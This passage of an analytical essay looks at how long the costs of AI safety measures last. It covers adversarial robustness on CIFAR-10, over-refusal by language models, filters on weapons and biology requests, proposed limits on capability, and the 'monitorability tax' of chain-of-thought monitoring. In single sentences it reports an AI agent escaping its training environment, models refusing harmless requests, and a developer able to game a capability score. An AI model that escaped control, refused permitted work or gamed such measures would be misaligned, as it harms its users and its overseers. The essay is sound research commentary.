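| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
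| Ordinary, with extra pictures | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with extra pictures | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The loss of accuracy on ordinary images fell from 7.9 points to 4.6 while robust accuracy rose by 12.7 points, so a better combination of the two had become possible. The attacks used to test robustness were weaker than those researchers use now, so the robust accuracy figures are somewhat too high.

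Raghunathan and colleagues also explain how correct extra examples can make a model worse when data are scarce. Suppose an outcome always equals the first of two features, and the second is irrelevant. A model trained on data in which neither feature varies gives both a weight of 0. It is then given one correct example in which both features and the outcome are 1. The simplest rule that fits gives each feature a weight of 0.5. This halves the error in the first feature's weight, but the model's predictions now also depend on the irrelevant feature. If the first feature has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 4, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 1.25. With enough varied examples, the model would learn the true rule and the problem would disappear.

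Adversarial training can add deliberately altered pictures to the training data, each of which carries information about a small region around one photograph. On CIFAR-10, adversarial and ordinary training differed less in accuracy on unaltered pictures as the training set grew.

Tsipras and colleagues found nearly the reverse. When they had few training pictures, especially of handwritten digits, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy, and it reduced accuracy only as they added more pictures. The two findings may describe different stages in the effect of adding data. Raghunathan and colleagues mention a theoretical result from the same period in which, for small attacks, the gap first widens with more data and then closes.

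The type of attack also matters. Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks to withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts in position. Robust accuracy rose from 0.2% to 73.9%, and ordinary accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%. A gain of 0.4 points on 10,000 pictures could be chance, so this is weak evidence that the training improves ordinary accuracy, but good evidence that it reduces it little, if at all. This is probably because a tilted photograph of a truck still looks like a truck.

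### The CIFAR-10 record since 2019

The next large improvement came from adversarial training with synthetic images, made by generators that had been trained on CIFAR-10. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) replaced an older generator with a newer one and kept almost everything else the same. Accuracy on both ordinary and adversarial images rose by more than four percentage points.

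The table shows the results of leading models under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. RobustBench, the field's main public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to rank models. The 2020 and 2021 rows come from Wang and colleagues' comparison with earlier work.

| Year | Training pictures besides CIFAR-10 | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 500,000 unlabelled pictures | 89.7% | 59.5% |
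| 2020 | None | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated pictures | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 2023 | 50 million from a better generator | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated pictures | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The 2019 row is Carmon and colleagues' model, which had scored 62.5% under older attacks. The 2024 row is Bartoldson and colleagues' best model. It was still first on the leaderboard in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists it as first in June. A modified version scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, but another attack reduced that to 73.1%, slightly below the original model's score.

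*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports consistent gains from training classifiers to match a generator's internal representations as well as using its images. But the top of the leaderboard had barely changed in two years.

### What remains, and what it would take to remove it

Papers on robust classifiers rarely report how well an ordinary network would have done. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes that comparison for 186 robust models. The ten most robust on CIFAR-10 averaged 93.65% accuracy on unaltered pictures, 5.85 points below the best ordinary model's 99.5%. On the 10,000 test pictures, the best ordinary model makes about 50 mistakes, while Bartoldson and colleagues' robust model makes about 630, roughly 13 times as many.

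This comparison exaggerates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the best ordinary model also has a different design. Bunzel therefore compared each robust model with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design, which reduced the average loss across all the CIFAR-10 models from 12.0 to 7.6 points. The network matched to Wang and colleagues' model scored 95.3%, only 2.1 points higher than that model. But the matched network is smaller and wasn't trained on generated pictures, so the loss could well be larger if the two were equal in size and training data.

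The accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models was larger on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the ten most robust models were on average 21.2 points below the best ordinary model. On ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs, the gap was 13.1 points even though the attack was half the size.

These gaps give developers a strong reason to forgo robustness. Suppose an attacker has altered 100 of every million pictures a system receives. Replacing the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model with the most robust one would prevent about 74 mistakes on the altered pictures but add about 58,000 on the unaltered ones. Yang and colleagues make the same point about self-driving cars, which mostly encounter ordinary street signs.

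Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more computation would solve the problem. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality, and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of pictures. A, B, α and β are fitted constants, and E is the loss that would remain with a network of unlimited size and unlimited data. Better pictures reduce both B and E.

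The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect generated pictures. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. That is at least a hundred million times the computation the researchers used for their best model. The estimate covers only robust accuracy, so it doesn't give the computation needed to eliminate the loss of ordinary accuracy. It also assumes the training methods of 2024. With better choices of network and data size, the researchers had already beaten the previous record using a network less than a third as large.

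Three members of the team then classified the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled their best model. If people would get all the other attacked pictures right, average human accuracy would be about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling. The researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures invalid because the attack had blurred the original object beyond recognition or turned it into something else. Without those pictures, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human figure rises to 96.5%. Three people from one laboratory are a small sample, but the result suggests that part of the model's apparent failure comes from flaws in the test.

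It also shows a weakness in the argument from distance. A well-chosen change of 8 levels can make people see the wrong animal, even though photographs of horses and deer may be 54 levels apart. The nearest-picture classifier would still label the changed picture "horse", and the benchmark would count that as correct. So for a small share of pictures, the attacker has something like the power that Tsipras and colleagues assumed.

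### A valid proof and a lasting cost

The 2018 theorem identified a real way for accuracy and robustness to conflict, but it couldn't give the size of the conflict in photographs, because that depends on how closely photographs resemble the theorem's invented data. Young's geometric account of safety costs in language models calls for the same caution, since it also starts from assumptions about how a model represents the world. Yang and colleagues proved that a classifier without the trade-off could exist, but six years later nobody had trained one for CIFAR-10.

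A forecaster who relied on the first proof in 2018 would have underestimated how far both accuracies could rise together, and one who relied on the second in 2020 would have expected the trade-off to disappear sooner than it has. The theorem about the amount of data was a better guide to progress because it gave researchers something specific to try: using more training images, which produced most of the gains that followed.

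## What does the record imply for forecasts?

After eight years, image classifiers have not regained all the accuracy they lose when trained to be robust, while small language models took only months to regain most of the reasoning ability they lost in safety training. Forecasters can use past cases like these to estimate how long the next loss from a safety measure will last, a method called reference-class forecasting. The estimate is rough because there are few cases and the published ones were probably easier than average to fix. The cause of a loss is a better basis for predicting how long it will last.

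In the table, "largely shrunk" means that a published method removed most of the measured loss, whether or not many developers adopted it.

| Cost | First reported | Largely shrunk | What reduced it | Did safety hold? | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image accuracy lost to robustness | 2018 | Only partly, by 2023 | More training pictures | Yes, robustness rose | About 6 points on CIFAR-10 and 21 on CIFAR-100 |
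| Ability lost to filtering the training text | 2021 | 2025 | A narrower target and a more precise filter | Yes, for weapons knowledge | Losses in neighbouring subjects |
| Test scores lost in RLHF | 2022 | 2022 | Larger models, replayed pretraining text | Yes in Anthropic's models, barely tested in InstructGPT | Losses in small models |
| Calibration lost after pretraining | 2023 | Not yet | Nothing clear | Overconfidence is itself a safety problem | Most of the loss |
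| Variety lost in RLHF | 2023 | Not yet | Different training, in some models | Rarely tested | Large losses in some models |
| Harmless requests refused | 2023 | 2026 | Better examples and rewards, but also less caution | Often not | Partial answers that fail experts |
| Reasoning lost in safety training | 2025 | 2025, in small models | Low-rank updates, examples in the model's own words | Mostly | Over-refusal; little evidence on large models |
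| Computation and refusals from weapons filters | January 2025 | January 2026 | Probes and cheaper first checks | Yes | About 1% more computation |
| Biology and security requests blocked | June 2026 | Only partly, by November 2026 | Better examples, looser rules | Unknown, since Anthropic published no miss rates | Most biology research, penetration testing |

The table leaves out the two reported gains because neither measure had a cost to begin with. Rewarding each step of a model's reasoning lost its advantage within about two years, when developers found a cheaper way to train reasoning. The gain from rewarding honesty and caution dates only from 2026.

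### How long does a cost last?

Five of the nine costs have largely shrunk. The fastest did so in the same year it was first reported and the slowest took four years, with a median of one year. One year is too short a forecast because it leaves out the four costs that have not largely shrunk. Three of those have already lasted at least three years, so the median for all nine must be between about three and four years.

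Nine cases are also too few for a base rate. They aren't a random sample, and even if they were, five successes out of nine would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 21% to 86%. The count depends on how one divides the cases. Treating calibration and variety as one cost gives five out of eight, and separating the biology blocks from the security blocks gives five out of ten.

A forecaster also has to decide which past cases resemble the new one. Suppose a developer plans a filter for a future model that is very good at designing proteins. Its cost could become low within a year, as it did for the weapons filters of 2025, or it could last, as it has for the biology filters of 2026, which still block most research. Both earlier cases are filters on biological knowledge from the same company, so the forecaster has to choose between them by judging why each one's cost was high.

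Scored forecasts of safety costs would show whose judgement to trust, but nobody appears to have published any. Some earlier predictions are too vague to score. Cotton-Barratt expected in 2024 that more capable systems would need more safety work, and the broader filters of 2026 fit that, but he gave no dates or amounts. Leike's guess that a 10% overhead could be prohibitive is specific enough to test. Anthropic's first weapons filters added more than twice that overhead, and a year later the company had cut it to roughly 1%. The cut is consistent with his guess, but a company would want to save that money even if 10% were tolerable.

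### Why the published cases look too favourable

Researchers have more reason to publish a repair that worked than one that failed. Suppose 20 teams each test a repair that changes nothing. At the usual standard of statistical significance, each team has a 2.5% chance of finding a gain by luck, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them will. If that team publishes and the others don't, readers see only a success. Readers also often lack the statistics they need to judge how likely it is that a result was luck. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

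The public record omits safeguards that nobody deployed. Suppose developers test ten safeguards internally and find six cheap enough to use. They improve those six, and five become much cheaper. They drop the other four as too expensive and never mention them. The public record then shows that costs fell sharply in five of six cases, when the true figure is five of ten. The missing cases are also the expensive ones, which matter most for predicting whether developers will adopt safeguards that cost a lot.

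Some costs appear to shrink because the tests stop detecting them. Ulurmak and Kurban describe a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, in which 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning that the leading models' scores were too close to distinguish the models well. Saturation was only somewhat less common in newer benchmarks, at 42.9% of those less than two years old compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. A saturated ability test can miss a loss of ability caused by a safety measure, and a saturated safety test can miss a loss of safety that a developer accepted to reduce that cost. The latter may have happened on the child-safety test, on which Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 both had perfect scores.

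The most recent figures on over-refusal and nearly all the figures on filters also come from the companies that sell the models. Ulurmak and Kurban accept a system card as good evidence of how a company says it tests its models, but not as independent evidence of how safe those models are compared with others. Outside testers have sometimes reached a less favourable conclusion. When Ford and colleagues sent the same attacks to older and newer models, Claude's flat refusals fell but its harmful answers increased.

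Results from small models can make forecasts too pessimistic or too optimistic. The smallest models in Anthropic's 2022 experiments lost ability from RLHF while the largest gained some, so a forecast based only on the small ones would have been too pessimistic. Forecasts based on the repairs for reasoning models might be too optimistic, since most of the evidence for those repairs comes from models with no more than 14 billion parameters. In Canale's calculation, a risk that takes up 1% of the safety effort in a small model can take up most of it in a large one.

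The first report of a cost can also exaggerate it. *Safety Tax* measured the loss of reasoning ability after training so crude that any careful method would have looked like a large improvement. In such a case, the cost did shrink, but part of the original cost came from a method that a competent developer might never have used.

### Costs that customers notice

Developers tend to fix the problems that customers notice, which would explain much of the table. When a chatbot refuses a request, fails at arithmetic or becomes more expensive, customers can take their business elsewhere, so developers assign engineers to these problems. Developers lose little by leaving less visible problems alone, because few customers check whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, or find out that a thousand other people got the same story idea.

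Refusals, test scores and the computation used by filters have all improved, but calibration and variety have not clearly improved. Fable 5 is a small test of the same idea, because Anthropic made the model's hidden safeguard on AI development visible only after a public outcry.

The loss of calibration has persisted even though calibration has had standard measures for years and OpenAI published a clear chart of the loss in 2023. This is evidence against the idea that researchers simply repair whatever they can measure. But the table lists only two costs that customers rarely notice, and both could have persisted because they are hard to fix.

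Customer demand cannot explain every improvement. Most of the work on reasoning models came from researchers studying small open models that few people pay to use. Researchers also improved data filtering, although most customers would hardly notice whether a model had been trained on text about dangerous pathogens.

Image recognition is a more serious exception, since anyone who uses a classifier notices when it makes more mistakes. Developers can avoid these extra mistakes more easily by leaving out the safeguard than by improving it. Most companies have little reason to deploy a robust classifier that makes 13 times as many mistakes on ordinary pictures, so few customers encounter the problem and complain. Customer pressure can therefore lead developers either to improve a safeguard or to remove it.

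Customers also see the refusals they receive but not the dangerous answers that other people receive. A developer that makes a model refuse less pleases the customers who were complaining, and nobody outside the company may notice that the model has become less safe. By early 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused far fewer harmless requests, but it also refused fewer harmful ones. A forecast that a visible cost will fall is therefore more likely to be right than a forecast that it will fall with no loss of safety.

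### What better data, training and identity checks can remove

Customer pressure leads developers to try to reduce the cost of a safety measure, but whether they succeed depends on what causes the cost. In August, Anthropic stopped most of Fable 5's blocks on questions about topics such as symptoms and laboratory results, but the blocks on virology remained.

The filter blocked requests about symptoms because it couldn't distinguish requests that an expert could tell apart by reading them. Better training examples can correct this, as they did in Anthropic's August update. If a future filter blocks requests that experts can recognise as harmless from the text alone, its developer will probably eliminate at least half of those blocks within a year.

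That forecast would be wrong if the developer retrained the filter on new examples and, a year later, experts still found more than half as many mistaken blocks as before. It is less certain whether the filter would still block harmful requests as well as it did. To make that possible to check, the developer would need to publish the share of harmful requests that got through before and after the retraining.

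If the loss comes from interference in the weights, researchers need better training methods instead, because the model may correctly recognise harmful requests and still lose skill in mathematics. Researchers had to adapt the remedies for chat models when reasoning models arrived, and the next way of building models will probably bring another loss. If outside researchers can train such models themselves, they will probably publish a way to recover most of the lost test scores within a year.

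This forecast would be wrong if several teams tried the known remedies for a year and still lost more than five points at equal safety. A loss that grew with model size in the controlled experiment Canale proposed would also count against it.

The forecast doesn't cover calibration, because careful changes to the weights don't remove a model's incentive to guess. Models will probably remain overconfident until developers reward them for expressing uncertainty. A leading developer could refute this prediction by comparing a model before and after training with the usual rewards and showing no loss of calibration.

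Better data and training cannot reveal hidden intent, but verified access can help people who can prove who they are. Everyone else will probably still face blocks on the most dangerous dual-use requests, and the blocks will cover more subjects when a new model makes attackers much more capable. This forecast would be refuted if a filter using only the text let nearly all legitimate researchers through while stopping as many attackers as before.

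A fall in the number of blocks would not by itself refute the forecast, because developers also stop blocking requests that other companies' models can already answer, and that does not make the filter any better at recognising intent.

### When the safeguard is a limit on ability

Some proposed safeguards work by making AI less capable than it could be. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards.

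The proposal followed a more technical one from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he had already written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki suggests measuring progress by how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, using log-perplexity, a score that is lower for better predictions. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a score of 0.69 means the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

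*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of the proposal. Developers would agree not to pass a certain score until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He also expects the main ways of checking a model's alignment to become less reliable.

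A limit of this kind could cause a long delay. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) studied OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found that the score had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then. Going from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken OpenAI about eleven months at the earlier rate and would take about seven weeks at the recent one. If the limit were 0.70 and the new monitoring methods took a year to develop, the developer would reach 0.68 about a year later than it otherwise could have. Such a delay is a safety cost in Yudkowsky's original sense.

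The acceleration is uncertain, however. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Toby Ord worries it is an artefact of the measurement, and that OpenAI acknowledges having only a small amount of unseen text to test on. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artefact.

An agreement between developers would remove one part of the cost. If only one of two companies with equally good models stops, its rival moves ahead and takes its customers. If both stop, neither loses customers to the other, although their users still have to wait for a better model. OpenAI has already stopped alone. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its training environment. OpenAI said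 this came "at a real competitive cost" but, as far as is publicly known, gave no figure. Constantin also notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own scores and welcomed shared measures, but pointed out that the score leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, illustrates the size of this omission with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining score but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability.

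Lorica also summarises Anthropic's concerns that a limit on pretraining would lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. The history of OpenAI's models supports the concern about reinforcement learning. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining scores despite being almost three years apart. A limit at that level would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years, including the shift to reasoning models.

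The measure also needs adjusting before companies can share it. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If the first company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the second into 130, they report losses of 1.0 and 0.77 per token, and the second model looks better. Davidmanheim raised this problem because Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. OpenAI staff replied that it was easy to correct, presumably by something like measuring the loss per word.

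In a comment on that post, Zach Stein-Perlman objected that a developer could deliberately worsen its score while barely harming the abilities it cared about. He also doubted that anyone would soon find strong evidence that it was safe to continue past a limit. He preferred a cap on computation or a mandatory delay before release.

Technical progress reduces most safety costs, but it raises the cost of an effective limit on ability, because the model that the developer gives up keeps getting better. If developers adopt such a limit, its cost will probably grow until they reach the safety milestone or abandon the limit. This forecast would be refuted by evidence that models held at the limit were as useful as more capable ones. But if overall capability kept rising at its old rate under a limit on perplexity, the cost would be low only because the limit wasn't restraining the models.

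### Paying for reasoning that people can check

Developers already face a milder version of the same choice. They can look for signs of misconduct in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which OpenAI found works much better than watching only the model's actions and answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that this method may be fragile and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it. One such decision is model size, because a larger model does more of its work in its internal calculations and so may need to write down less of its reasoning.

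OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared models whose pretraining computation varied by a factor of about a hundred. In general, a smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and its reasoning was easier to monitor. But the smaller model needed more computation to answer, and it was slightly less capable than the larger model would have been with the same computation. OpenAI calls this loss a "monitorability tax" and says developers may have to accept it as they use models where more is at stake.

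To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a large model uses 1 unit of computation per token and writes 1,000 tokens, or 1,000 units in total. A model a quarter of the size uses 0.25 units per token but needs 6,000 tokens, or 1,500 units. The smaller model's more readable answer takes 50% more computation, and the user probably waits longer for it. OpenAI's comparison doesn't include waiting time. The researchers trained each model only once, so the actual increase in computation could differ considerably between training runs.

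Customers would notice the higher price and the longer wait, but most would never know whether anyone could monitor the model's reasoning. The same pressure that reduced needless refusals would therefore push developers towards the larger, less readable model. Without a shared rule or a law, most developers will probably avoid the more readable design whenever it is much more expensive or slower. That forecast would be wrong if they chose the more readable design at a clear commercial loss. The conflict would disappear if larger models became as easy to monitor as smaller ones of the same ability, with no extra computation.
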